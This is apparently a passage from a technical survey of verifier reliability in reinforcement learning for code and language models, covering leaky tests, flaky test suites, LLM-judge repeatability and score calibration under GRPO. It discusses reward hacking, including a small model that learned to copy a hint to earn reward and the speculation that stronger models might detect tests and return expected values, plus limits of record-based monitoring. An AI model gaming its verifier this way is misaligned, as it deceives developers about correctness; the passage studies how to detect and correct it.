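
On new tasks, the models trained with the larger test sets were only 0.20 points better than the others. The 90% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to +0.74, and its upper bound was well below the 1.5-point threshold for harm set in advance. Both sets of models improved on the untrained model, so a failure to learn doesn't explain the small difference.

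The policy also did not learn to produce more false positives. They made up 14.5% of rewarded responses in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change too small to distinguish from chance. When the experiment was repeated with other models, the share fell slightly for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and stayed flat for Llama-3.2-1B. The author then trained both models again from the start for 800 steps and still found no increase. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong evidence against an increase, but the Llama runs would have missed a rise of about four percentage points 63% of the time.

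The author checked all 2,821 false positives from the main experiment and found that about 48% were programs that were actually wrong, which makes these findings harder to dismiss. The others failed the larger test sets for reasons such as faulty generated tests or time limits. In about 12% to 14% of the groups where any program passed the original tests, every program that passed was a false positive, so all of the positive advantage in those groups went to false positives.

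Training still didn't amplify the errors, perhaps because they had little in common. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, a response containing "python" earned a reward on every problem, so training kept strengthening the same habit. A weak MBPP test accepts a particular wrong result on one task, and learning to produce that result doesn't help the policy with the next task. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and a search of the accepted programs found no signs of deliberate cheating.

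The wrong results were also mostly mistakes that the models already made before training, rather than new ones they learned from the weak tests. On 9 of the 11 tasks that the author examined, the typical wrong result was at least as common among the untrained models' programs that passed the weak tests as it was after training.

False positives made up 45.9% of rewarded responses on tasks identified as leaky before training, and 2.1% on the rest. Training could therefore hurt performance on leaky tasks without the average showing it. On new tasks with leaky tests, Qwen did 1.60 points worse when trained with the weak tests than with the larger test sets. But DeepSeek did 1.39 points better with the weak tests, and the comparison wasn't part of the original plan, so these results don't establish a pattern.

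The study covers small models, short programs and at most 800 steps. Its results show that a leaky test suite can inflate the reward without damaging the policy, but they don't establish that this holds for more capable policies or longer training. A stronger model might find a trick that works across tasks, such as detecting the tests and returning the expected values.

### When reward rises while correctness falls

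Moya and colleagues give an exact condition for the point at which exploitation starts to reduce correctness. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct response, so J can't be negative. Let *a* be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and *h* the share of those that are wrong. The share of all responses that are correct is *a*(1 − *h*), and it changes at the rate:

(1 − *h*) × d*a*/d*t* − *a* × d*h*/d*t*

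The first term is the gain from accepting more responses, and the second is the loss from more errors among them. Correctness falls when the loss exceeds the gain. For example, if acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the share of errors among accepted responses rises from 20% to 40%, the reward rises but correctness falls from 40% to 36%. If training follows the exact gradient of the average reward, acceptance never falls, so a developer watching the reward would see nothing wrong.

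Whether *h* grows depends on two effects. First, accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to how common they are, so they tend to reinforce themselves. Second, the policy's shared parameters can strengthen or counteract this. Learning the task helps accepted errors become more common if the changes that make correct responses more likely than rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses, but it can eliminate them if those changes favour correct responses over accepted errors.

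In small simulated decision problems, the outcome depended on the share of accepted responses that were wrong at the start of training. When 10% were wrong, correctness and reward both improved. At 30%, correctness improved at first and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the beginning. The 30% case follows the same course as the common shortcut in the earlier table, and a developer who checked correctness only early in training would miss the decline.

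### Why the training record can't settle the matter

Suppose a developer saves every prompt, response, verdict and update from a training run, and the verifier would give the same verdicts whether all the responses it accepts are correct or some are wrong. In both cases, the same random choices would lead to the same responses, updates and record, so an alarm based only on that record would go off in both or in neither. Moya and colleagues conclude that the alarm's chance of detecting accepted errors equals its chance of a false alarm.

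A developer who knows that some accepted responses are wrong still can't use the record to tell which ones, because swapping the labels of the correct and incorrect accepted responses would leave the record unchanged. An update that reduces errors under the original labels would reduce correct responses under the swapped ones. No method that uses only the record can therefore guarantee fewer errors without risking correct responses. This includes a KL penalty, which limits how far the policy moves without identifying the right direction.

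The argument rules out a general guarantee, but useful warnings are still possible. A developer who reads a response full of empty answer boxes knows that it doesn't solve the problem, because their knowledge of the task excludes the world where the response is correct. The proof applies to monitors without that knowledge.

An audit gives the true label of an accepted response, and Moya and colleagues use these labels to adjust each update. They estimate the policy change that would make the audited errors more likely, remove any part of it that would affect the overall acceptance rate, and move the policy in the opposite direction from what remains. The adjustment doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate grows, and the verifier rejects no correct responses, so any probability taken from accepted errors goes to correct responses.

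One test of this used Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, on a task of replacing digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right last two digits and wrong digits before them, so the model could earn a reward by copying the hint. The model first trained on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% wrong responses that the verifier would accept and 40% responses that it would reject. If the model had reproduced that mixture exactly, J would have been 0.57.

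After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% of responses were correct. These figures imply a final J of about 0.006, which is still positive. When every accepted response was audited, 97.2% of responses were correct. When each accepted response had a one in four chance of an audit, 95.2% were correct.

The adjustment doesn't need to cover every error, but reducing the audited errors must also reduce the unaudited ones. This was easy to achieve here because nearly all the errors came from copying the hint. The audit labels were also accurate. Auditing accepted responses at random can give an unbiased estimate of the right adjustment if each response has a known, nonzero chance of being audited, but the estimate becomes noisy when that chance is small. Partial auditing may be less effective for a leaky test suite, where errors differ from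 task to task and correcting one may do little to prevent others.

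## What does flakiness do to the learning signal?

A weak test repeats its mistake, accepting the same wrong program every time it runs. Other errors come and go. A test may time out because the server is busy, or an LLM judge may sample a different verdict. For a response *y*, let *a*(*y*) be the probability that the verifier accepts it on a fresh run under the same conditions. If *a* is 0 or 1, the verdict never changes. Otherwise, two independent runs disagree with probability:

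2*a*(1 − *a*)

This is the chance of an acceptance followed by a rejection, plus the chance of the reverse. Its maximum is 0.5, when *a* is 0.5. Averaging it over the policy's responses gives the verifier's flakiness. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of LLM judges for code, estimates repeatability by submitting each case twice in separate sessions and counting how often the decisions match.

TPR is the average of *a* over correct responses, and FPR is its average over incorrect ones, so J doesn't show how *a* varies from response to response. The two verifiers compared earlier each reject a tenth of correct responses. When run twice on the same correct response, the one that errs by chance gives different verdicts 18% of the time, while the other never does.

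Low flakiness doesn't make a verifier valid. A grader that passes everything has a flakiness of 0 and a J of 0. Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that two such graders agree 100% of the time, and therefore separates whether a verifier ran reliably from whether its judgement distinguishes good programs from bad ones.

Flaky errors should usually do less damage than repeatable ones at the same TPR and FPR, because they can average out over training and a policy can't learn to trigger a failure unrelated to its response. But flakiness still lowers J and adds noise to the updates.

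### How flakiness lowers Youden's index

Suppose a fault flips each verdict with probability *e*, whatever the response. The verifier then accepts a correct response if it would have accepted it anyway and no flip occurs, or if it would have rejected it and a flip does occur:

new TPR = TPR × (1 − *e*) + (1 − TPR) × *e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*) × TPR

FPR changes in the same way, and subtracting one from the other cancels the lone *e*:

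new J = (1 − 2*e*) × J

A flip rate of 5% therefore lowers a J of 0.8 to 0.72.

Infrastructure faults mostly turn passes into failures, since a crashed test rarely counts as a pass. If a share *s* of runs fail spuriously, regardless of the response, TPR, FPR and J are all multiplied by 1 − *s*, so J keeps its sign. This need not hold when spurious failures depend on the response. If correct programs run longer than incorrect ones, time limits make the error systematic as well as flaky. They lower TPR more than FPR, and the policy can raise its reward by writing faster but less thorough programs.

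Small failure rates add up when a program must pass every test. If each of *n* tests fails spuriously with probability *f*, independently of the others, a correct program passes the suite with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 300 tests and a spurious failure rate of 0.1%, this is 0.999^300, or about 0.74, so the suite rejects about 26% of correct programs.

| Spurious failures per test | 3 tests | 105 tests | 300 tests |
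|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.03% of correct programs rejected | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 10.0% | 25.9% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 65.2% | 95.1% |

Adding tests to a weak suite catches more faulty programs, but each new test is another chance for a correct program to fail. If J is 0.8, a new test with a spurious failure rate of 0.1% raises J only if it catches enough faulty programs to cut FPR by about 0.08 percentage points. An early test will usually manage that, but the 300th may not. (If one network fault fails fifty tests at once, the tests aren't independent and the suite rejects fewer correct programs than the formula predicts.)

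Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the scale of reward differences, so partial credit does little to limit the effect of a spurious failure. If one program in a group of 16 correct programs spuriously fails 1 of 300 tests, it scores 0.997 while the rest score 1, but it gets practically the same advantage as if it had failed every test.

Like random flips of single responses, this problem grows as the policy improves and more groups contain only correct programs. With a 26% rejection rate, at least one program gets rejected in 91% of groups of eight correct programs. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training coding agents. In one run, the share of groups in which all eight responses to a task earned the same reward rose from 44.7% to 51.4%, because groups in which every response succeeded became more common.

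### What reruns can fix

A developer can run the verifier several times on each response and combine the verdicts. The table compares rules for combining three independent runs, using two invented verifiers. Without spurious failures, the test suite would accept all correct programs and 20% of incorrect ones, but 26% of its runs fail spuriously. On each run, the LLM judge accepts a correct response with probability 0.8 and an incorrect one with probability 0.3.

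| Rule | Suite: TPR | FPR | J | Judge: TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.740 | 0.148 | 0.592 | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| Accept if any run passes | 0.982 | 0.196 | **0.786** | 0.992 | 0.657 | 0.335 |
| Accept if most runs pass | 0.832 | 0.166 | 0.666 | 0.896 | 0.216 | **0.680** |
| Accept only if all runs pass | 0.405 | 0.081 | 0.324 | 0.512 | 0.027 | 0.485 |

Accepting a response if any run passes, which amounts to retrying every failure, raises both TPR and FPR. This works well for this suite because all of its chance errors are false failures, but it makes the judge worse because an incorrect response gets three chances to be accepted. Real test suites can also pass by chance. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) took a program that a benchmark had marked as wrong and ran it nine times. It failed eight times and passed once,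 so a developer who retried failures often enough would have accepted it.

Retrying can also hide a flaky task. Ding and colleagues mention a training pipeline that retries a failing reference solution up to ten times. A reference solution that passes only 30% of its runs would pass at least once in ten attempts about 97% of the time. The task would look sound, but its tests would then reject most correct solutions in training. Running the reference solution a fixed number of times and counting its failures gives a better estimate of how flaky the task is.

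Majority voting moves each response's acceptance probability towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. If the verifier accepts a particular correct response only 40% of the time, a vote of three accepts it 35% of the time and a vote of eleven only 25%. Voting therefore makes the verdict more repeatable but more often wrong, and an error that would have averaged out over training becomes nearly permanent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) studied repeated judgements on 29 tasks and found that it took an average of 11 votes to recover the majority verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability. That majority verdict may itself be wrong, and 11 calls per response is a lot of computation.

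Voting also needs independent errors. If three runs share a broken server, all three fail and the vote adds nothing. Different judges may also make the same mistakes, so *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes the correlation between judges' errors in its audit of eight judges.

A developer who can pay for several runs could also reward each response with the share of runs it passes. Averaging in this way leaves J at its single-run value, but it reduces the noise without turning random errors into consistent ones. A majority vote gives the invented judge a higher J, but averaging is safer when the judge is usually wrong about some responses and the developer doesn't know which.

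When failures cluster at startup, ignoring the early runs helps more than taking a vote across all of them. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta turns developers' sessions with a coding assistant into benchmark tasks. A useful test must fail on the code as it was before the developer's change, so a spurious failure can make an irrelevant test look useful. Meta runs each test three times and counts only the third result, because early runs often fail while the system is still setting up the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the code runs. It also discards a test if its log matches a known infrastructure fault. The warm-up runs remove startup failures, but they don't help with a test that fails at random 10% of the time.

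### Whole-group and partial outages

An outage that fails every response in a group removes the group's learning signal, which wastes computation but does not change the policy. In the experiments, flips shared by a whole group likewise did little harm at moderate rates.

A partial outage is worse. Suppose all eight responses are correct and the sandbox fails for three of them. Those three get an advantage of −1.29 and the other five get +0.77, so the policy moves away from three correct programs. These errors cancel over many groups if the outage is random, but if it tends to affect longer responses or heavier programs, the policy learns to avoid those.

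Recording an outage as "no verdict" instead of 0 lets the training software leave the response out. Du and colleagues exclude responses that end in an infrastructure failure from the group's advantage calculation and the update. They trained one model separately in three harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its context. They excluded 2.4% of responses in OpenHands SDK, 6.4% in OpenCode and 7.1% in Claude Code. The main cause was setup failures in OpenCode and timeouts in Claude Code. Excluding timeouts carries some risk because the policy then escapes a penalty for wasting time. Du and colleagues limit this risk by keeping the verdict when a response reaches its limit on turns or tokens.

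Without such records, an outage can look like a failure of learning. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, the validation reward fell from 0.556 to 0.150. Only 60 of 172 attempts had reached the verifier, because of problems in task setup. Counting the other 112 as zeros would by itself lower 0.556 to about 0.19, which accounts for most of the drop. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says that the coding model's developers first blamed their algorithm for unstable training and spent considerable effort tuning it. They later traced a significant portion of the failures to the environment. In the worst cases, one sandbox fault left the model with empty observations for about 40 steps, which corrupted the reward for the whole attempt.

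Some teams try to remove bad environments before training. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes a check of all 14,601 environments, with a limited number of retries for intermittent errors. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) lists benchmark tasks that its developers skipped because of environment problems. Checks like these find tasks that are always broken, but may miss faults that appear only when thousands of attempts compete for the same machines.

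### Where flakiness comes from

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) summarizes software engineering research as finding that 2% to 16% of test failures in large projects are flaky. This is a share of failures, not the chance that a correct program fails. If 5% of runs fail and a tenth of those failures are flaky, only 0.5% of runs fail spuriously.

Timing and computing resources are common causes of flakiness. A test may wait a fixed time for something that takes longer on a busy machine, or the whole suite may exceed its time limit. In one of Du and colleagues' runs, verification took a median of 4.1 seconds, but the slowest 1% of cases took more than 15 minutes. A five-minute limit would have failed those cases regardless of the code. Sometimes the tested project is unstable. For a project called Teleport, Ding and colleagues ran two accepted solutions and the reference solution three times each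 under the same configuration, and each had the same intermittent crash in one run.

Tests that use the network depend on a service someone else runs, and a software package can change between downloads. Developers often cut off the network and store the packages in advance, which removes a source of flakiness but can introduce a repeatable error. Ding and colleagues rebuilt a cache containing only the packages that the reference solutions needed, then tried it on 11 tasks selected because this restriction was likely to matter. The reference solution passed on every task, but 6 of 15 other accepted solutions failed every run. Some of the six used a different version of a library, and all six passed once they had the packages they needed. In a broader sample, another grader's offline setting rejected none of the 59 accepted solutions it could have affected, although a count of zero doesn't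 rule out a problem.

Tests written by AI agents may be flakier than tests written by people. Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test Presence*, searched test files for fixed waits, network calls, file access, random numbers and uses of the system clock. They report a rate of 0.41 for files from agents and 0.30 for files from people. These patterns are only warning signs, since a test that opens a file may be stable, and the researchers did not measure how often the tests' verdicts changed.

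Du and colleagues list three environment failures that detach the reward from what the agent did:

| Failure | Effect on the verdict | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The grader applies the reference solution itself (2.5% of inspected tasks) | Can pass whatever the agent did | Remove the task, and raise an alarm if rewards stop varying |
| The grader needs the network | Changes with an outside service | Store everything the tests need in the task's image |
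| The repository is only partly built | Can fail even if the agent's code is correct | Stop at once and report a setup failure instead of a reward of 0 |

Only the network failure is likely to be flaky. A grader that always applies the reference solution is repeatable, but its J is 0. Rerunning it would not reveal the fault, but submitting a single empty solution would, because the grader would pass it.

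### Rerunning 1,929 archived evaluations

Ding and colleagues measured how often verdicts change by rerunning part of an archive from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and uses test verdicts to compare the resulting versions. The archive holds 6,006 evaluations, each of one agent version on one task from SWE-bench Verified. For 1,929 of these, they ran the saved code six times each, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one. Each run used a fresh container (a packaged software environment) without network access. They fixed the protocol before collecting the data, and all 11,574 runs finished.

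They later repeated everything on a second machine, then tried rebuilt images, the stored templates from which containers start. The table's last two rows compare majority verdicts over three runs with four processors.

| Comparison | Evaluations that differed | Where the differences arose |
|---|---|---|
| Three runs with four processors | 2 | One task from the Sphinx project |
| Archived verdict against all six reruns | 23 | A revised test list (7), tests that need a web page (9), no known cause (7) |
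| First machine against second | 10 | The 7 with no known cause, and timing-sensitive or unstable tests |
| Original images against rebuilt ones | 16 | 8 alongside a different version of the test runner, the rest on timing-sensitive or unstable tests |

On one machine, the verdicts rarely changed between runs. If each run passes with probability *a*, three runs give a mixed result with probability 3*a*(1 − *a*) and two runs disagree with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*). Two mixed results in 1,929 therefore imply that a pair of runs disagrees about 0.07% of the time. Cutting the processor allowance changed the majority verdict on those two evaluations and no others. Flakiness this rare would have almost no effect on J.

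The 23 stable disagreements have little to do with chance. For seven, the benchmark's maintainers had dropped a required test since the original run. Nine involved tests that fetch a web page, which the reruns couldn't reach. The last seven involved programs for one Django task, which passed all 42 runs on the first machine and failed all 42 on the second, where database errors matched those in the archive. Each machine looked perfectly reliable on its own, but a training system that split a group of identical programs between them would get mixed verdicts.

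The rebuilt images changed 16 majority verdicts, or 0.83%. Eight of these evaluations failed every run on the original images and passed every run on the rebuilt ones. The test runner's version also differed, but Ding and colleagues didn't isolate it as the cause. A developer who updates images during a long training run may therefore change the reward for the same program without noticing.

None of this changed the archive's two main results. The best agent version had solved 100 of 200 tasks and the runner-up 87, and the full system still ranked above two reduced variants. Reversing the choice of best version would have taken at least 13 wrong verdicts, all in that version's favor. Swapping the top two systems in the ranking would have taken only seven, fewer than the 23 disagreements. Their order held partly because none of those disagreements involved the second-place variant.

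These stable decisions don't show that the same verifier is safe to train on. The choice between 100 and 87 successes draws on about 200 verdicts and has a wide margin, whereas GRPO compares perhaps eight verdicts on one task, and a single wrong one changes every advantage in the group. The reruns also kept the archive's history fixed. In training, a wrong verdict changes the policy, and therefore the responses that the verifier scores next. Ding and colleagues couldn't reconstruct the archive's intermediate selections, where a few verdicts might have changed the course of the search, and they say that their results don't cover learning that adapts to the verdicts.

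The conditions were also less demanding than those of a large training run. The evaluations came from three software projects, and the original reruns used at most 24 containers at once. The study is good evidence that well-isolated tests can be very repeatable, but it provides little evidence about repeatability on overloaded clusters like those that caused problems for the KAT-Coder developers.

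### How repeatable are LLM judges?

LLM judges add a source of flakiness that test suites don't have, because a language model normally samples its output. Setting the sampling temperature to 0, which makes the model choose its most likely token at each step, doesn't fully remove this flakiness. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same pairs of answers to 50 prompts ten times at temperature 0. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 prompts. On the other ten prompts, about a third of all pairs of runs disagreed, which makes the disagreement rate 6.4% across all 50 prompts. Of the models being compared, the same one had more wins in every run.

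That overall rate is about 90 times the rate in Ding and colleagues' test suites, although the tasks are too different for a precise comparison. The instability was concentrated in a few cases, probably those where the two answers were hardest to tell apart. If correctness judgements behave in the same way, running the judge twice and checking for disagreement is an easy way to find responses that need a better verifier, but it misses any response that the judge gets wrong every time.

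Other studies report Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when runs always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found values of only 0.265 to 0.563 for three models on MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks. The most consistent of them, Qwen 3, repeated its judgement in all three runs on 61.3% of cases. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports much higher values, including on the same benchmark:

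| Judge | MT-Bench: alpha | Verdicts changed by swapping the order | JudgeBench: alpha | Verdicts changed by swapping the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.979 | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.978 | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 0.896 | 38.0% |
| GLM-5 | 0.934 | 9.6% | 0.840 | 22.7% |

Different models and scoring procedures could explain the gap between the two studies. *Rating Roulette* also found that repeatability varied with which quality the judge was rating, and was especially low for fluency. A developer therefore has to measure repeatability with the judge, prompt and settings used in training, rather than rely on a figure from a published benchmark.

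A judge can be repeatable without being valid. Qwen 3 8B had the highest alpha in the table on both benchmarks, but swapping the order of the two answers changed more than a third of its verdicts on JudgeBench. Rerunning it in a fixed order would mostly reproduce that bias. A judge that grades one response at a time can't have this order bias, but length or tone may sway it just as consistently.

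Average scores can hide flakiness in individual verdicts. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini score 200 cases per task ten times. The 95% intervals around the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones but about as wide as the gaps between neighbours in the ranking. In training, each verdict also applies to its own response before any averaging across groups.

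Repeated runs provide more information than a single verdict. If a judge evaluates two responses ten times each and accepts the first eight times and the second five times, a developer could use 0.8 and 0.5 as rewards. These numbers estimate *a*(*y*), the chance that the judge will accept each response on another run, which can be far from the chance that the response is correct.

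## When does a verifier's calibration matter for training?

Many verifiers output a score *s* between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. Such a verifier is calibrated if its scores match how often responses are correct, so that for every score α:

P(correct | *s* = α) = α

A better-calibrated score is not always a better reward. Some kinds of miscalibration have no effect on GRPO, and a perfectly calibrated score can provide no training signal.

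### Calibration and discrimination

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), a developer sorts responses into bins by score and compares each bin's mean score with the share of its responses that are correct. If bin *m* holds *n_m* of the *n* responses:

ECE = Σ (*n_m* / *n*) × |share correct in bin *m* − mean score in bin *m*|

Suppose a verifier gives each of 100 responses one of three scores:

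| Score | Responses | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.12. Half of it comes from the highest score, where the verifier is badly overconfident. (With few responses in a bin, chance alone creates a gap, so small samples tend to exaggerate ECE.)

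The Brier score is the average of (*s* − *c*)², where *s* is the verifier's score and *c* is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that it is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest when *s* equals the true probability of success. The Brier score here is 0.162. Miscalibration, the average squared gap between *s* and the fraction of responses with that score that are correct, accounts for 0.023. The other 0.139 arises because the verifier gives the same score to correct and incorrect responses.

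AUC instead measures discrimination, which depends only on the order of the scores. It is the chance that a random correct response scores higher than a random incorrect one, counting ties as half, and here it is 0.82.

Replacing the three scores with 0.04, 0.40 and 0.60 makes this verifier perfectly calibrated without changing its AUC. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) found a similar effect with real LLM judges. It tested 17 ways of recalibrating their scores, and 14 significantly reduced the error, but the median rank correlation with human judgements was 0.494 both before and after. This is expected for methods that apply a non-decreasing function to the scores, because such a function can't reverse the order of two responses, though it can create ties.

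A verifier can also be calibrated without distinguishing correct responses from incorrect ones. If it gives every response a score of 0.26, the overall share correct, its ECE is 0. But its AUC is 0.5, every advantage in every group is zero, and the policy learns nothing from it.

### Youden's index for scores

J extends naturally to scores:

J = mean score of correct responses − mean score of incorrect responses

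This equals TPR − FPR when every score is 0 or 1. For other scores, it is the J of a verifier that accepts each response with probability *s*, or equivalently of one that draws a new acceptance cut-off between 0 and 1 for every response. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) trains language models to write programs that solve physics problems, using a reward that falls smoothly as a program's error grows. It similarly interprets this reward as the chance that the error is below a randomly drawn tolerance.

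If a score is calibrated, J has a simple formula. The following proof does not come from a published paper and uses only the definitions. Let π be the share of responses that are correct. The two mean scores are:

- correct responses: E[*sc*] / π
- incorrect responses: (E[*s*] − E[*sc*]) / (1 − π)

Calibration means that E[*c* | *s*] = *s*. Averaging over all scores gives E[*s*] = π, and multiplying by *s* before averaging gives E[*sc*] = E[*s*²]. Substituting both:

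J = E[*s*²] / π − (π − E[*s*²]) / (1 − π) = (E[*s*²] − π²) / (π(1 − π)) = Var(*s*) / (π(1 − π))

A calibrated score can't have a negative J on the responses for which it is calibrated, because a variance can't be negative. J is 0 only if the score is constant, and 1 only if every score is 0 or 1, in which case a calibrated verifier never makes a mistake.

The table compares the three scores for the same 100 responses.

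| Score | ECE | Brier | AUC | J | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.12 | 0.162 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Recalibrated | 0 | 0.139 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Constant | 0 | 0.192 | 0.50 | 0 | undefined |

Recalibration lowered J because it moved the scores closer together. That doesn't slow GRPO, which divides by the scores' standard deviation. The earlier formula for relative speed, J√(π(1 − π))/σ, is the correlation between score and correctness. Of all the rewards a developer could compute from the original score alone, the calibrated one has the highest correlation with correctness. But here recalibration raises it only from 0.52 to 0.53, so this verifier's ECE of 0.12 slows learning by about 1%, if its errors are random and groups are large.

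The formula also helps explain a result in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), which proves that policy gradient training is slow when the reward varies little over the initial policy's responses. A more accurate reward model therefore isn't always a better teacher. The variance of a calibrated score is proportional to J, so low variance means that the score separates correct from incorrect responses poorly. If the score is miscalibrated, though, even high variance may be mostly noise.

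### How miscalibration can reverse the direction of learning

AUC is the share of pairs of correct and incorrect responses that the verifier puts in the right order, while J is the average difference between their scores. Confident errors on a minority of pairs can therefore make J negative. Suppose a verifier gives every correct response 0.5, 60% of incorrect responses 0.4 and the other 40% of them 0.8. Its AUC is 0.6, but the mean score of incorrect responses is 0.56, so J is 0.5 − 0.56 = −0.06 and training would push the policy towards incorrect responses.

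Recalibrating the scores with isotonic regression fixes this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the method as fitting a non-decreasing step function from scores to observed outcomes. If half of the responses are correct, it changes 0.4 to 0 and both 0.5 and 0.8 to about 0.71, which raises J to 0.43. The verifier still can't distinguish its confident errors from correct responses, but it now gives both the same reward instead of rewarding the errors more.

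Calibration matters most in cases like this, where the verifier gives its highest scores to wrong responses. If it had only been overconfident about responses that were usually correct, the policy would have learned almost as well without the correction.

### Calibration across a dataset and within a prompt

GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, but developers usually measure calibration over a whole dataset. Calibration measured this way guarantees that J isn't negative over the dataset as a whole, but J can still be negative on individual prompts.

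The earlier verifier that was more lenient on easy prompts had a J of 0.38 overall but −0.1 on every prompt. Of the responses it accepted, 69% were correct, compared with 31% of those it rejected. If it output 0.69 and 0.31 instead of 1 and 0, it would be perfectly calibrated over the dataset, but incorrect responses would still score higher on average than correct ones on every prompt. GRPO would compute the same advantages, so accuracy would fall just as it did with the uncalibrated verdicts.

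AUC has the same weakness. Suppose half of the prompts are easy, with 80% of responses correct, and half are hard, with 20% correct. A verifier that gives 0.8 to every response on the easy prompts and 0.2 to every response on the hard ones has an ECE of 0 and an AUC of 0.80. It separates easy prompts from hard ones perfectly, but it provides no learning signal because all responses to the same prompt get the same score.

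*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) avoids this by calculating AUC separately for each problem. For a reward model on mathematics, the mean AUC was 0.597, and the model did no better than chance on about 30% of problems. The paper uses the scores to decide which responses to check first, which requires only that higher-ranked responses are more likely to be correct. Training on such scores would push the policy the wrong way on some of those problems, unless the AUCs below 0.5 are due to small samples.

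### Which distortions GRPO removes

GRPO subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so adding a constant to every score in a group or multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the advantages. Here are four responses with scores of 0.95, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.35, and the advantages that different versions of those scores would produce.

| Reward | A | B | C | D |
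|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | +1.53 | +0.22 | −0.65 | −1.09 |
| Half the score, plus 0.3 | +1.53 | +0.22 | −0.65 | −1.09 |
| Score cubed | +1.67 | −0.13 | −0.70 | −0.84 |
| 1 if the score is at least 0.5 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 if the cubed score is at least 0.5 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

If the original scores were calibrated, those in the second row would be badly miscalibrated, but they train the policy identically. Cubing also preserves the order, but it changes the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, so B goes from a small push up to a small push down. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately changes the gaps by raising each normalized score's distance from the group mean to a power above 1, which widens the larger gaps without changing the order.

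Training on ranks, as *GOPO* (2026) does, removes every order-preserving distortion. *GOPO* reports higher average rewards than GRPO throughout training on tasks without verifiable answers. But with ranks, a difference of 0.01 counts the same as one of 0.6, so any reliable information in the sizes of the differences is lost.

Miscalibration does more harm when the cut-off is fixed. In the last two rows, the same distortion changes B from an acceptance to a rejection. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) reports a real example from a test of reward models on translations of problems into formal logic. A process reward model, which scores a response step by step, ranked responses respectably but found only 15.8% of its target cases at a cut-off of 0.5, so its J at that cut-off was at most 0.158. Its ECE was 0.119, slightly better than the 0.132 of an outcome reward model that found 58.5%, so ECE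 would not have revealed the problem. Moving the cut-off might solve it without recalibration.

Normalization also enlarges small differences, so a program that spuriously fails one test in 300 could be penalized as much as one that fails every test. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines this effect for an extra reward given to agents for predicting what they will observe next. When that reward accounts for most of the variation in total reward, reducing its weight does not change the update.

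Cui and colleagues show that noise distorts normalized scores in proportion to its size divided by the group's standard deviation. Their critic learns to distinguish a teacher model's responses from a student's rather than to judge correctness. With an existing method, about 8.5% of groups had a spread below 15% of the overall spread, and this share hardly changed over 1,500 steps. A calibrated verifier has the same problem late in training, when nearly all responses deserve a high score and the remaining differences are mostly noise.

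Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores, so their scale matters. If a verifier spreads its scores twice as widely on coding prompts as on mathematics prompts, the coding prompts get twice the weight. Adding a different constant to each prompt's scores still has no effect, because Dr. GRPO subtracts the prompt's mean score. But if a developer fine-tunes on the highest-scoring responses from the whole dataset, those constants affect which prompts the training examples come from.

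### Distortion that depends on the type of response

Normalization can't remove an error that favours some responses in a group over others. A score can contain such errors and still be perfectly calibrated. Suppose a policy's responses to a prompt are half long and half short, and the verifier gives each a score of 0.7 or 0.3:

| | Scored 0.7 | Correct, if scored 0.7 | Correct, if scored 0.3 | Mean score | Correct overall |
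|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 60% | 60% | 15% | 0.54 | 42% |
| Short | 40% | 85% | 40% | 0.46 | 58% |

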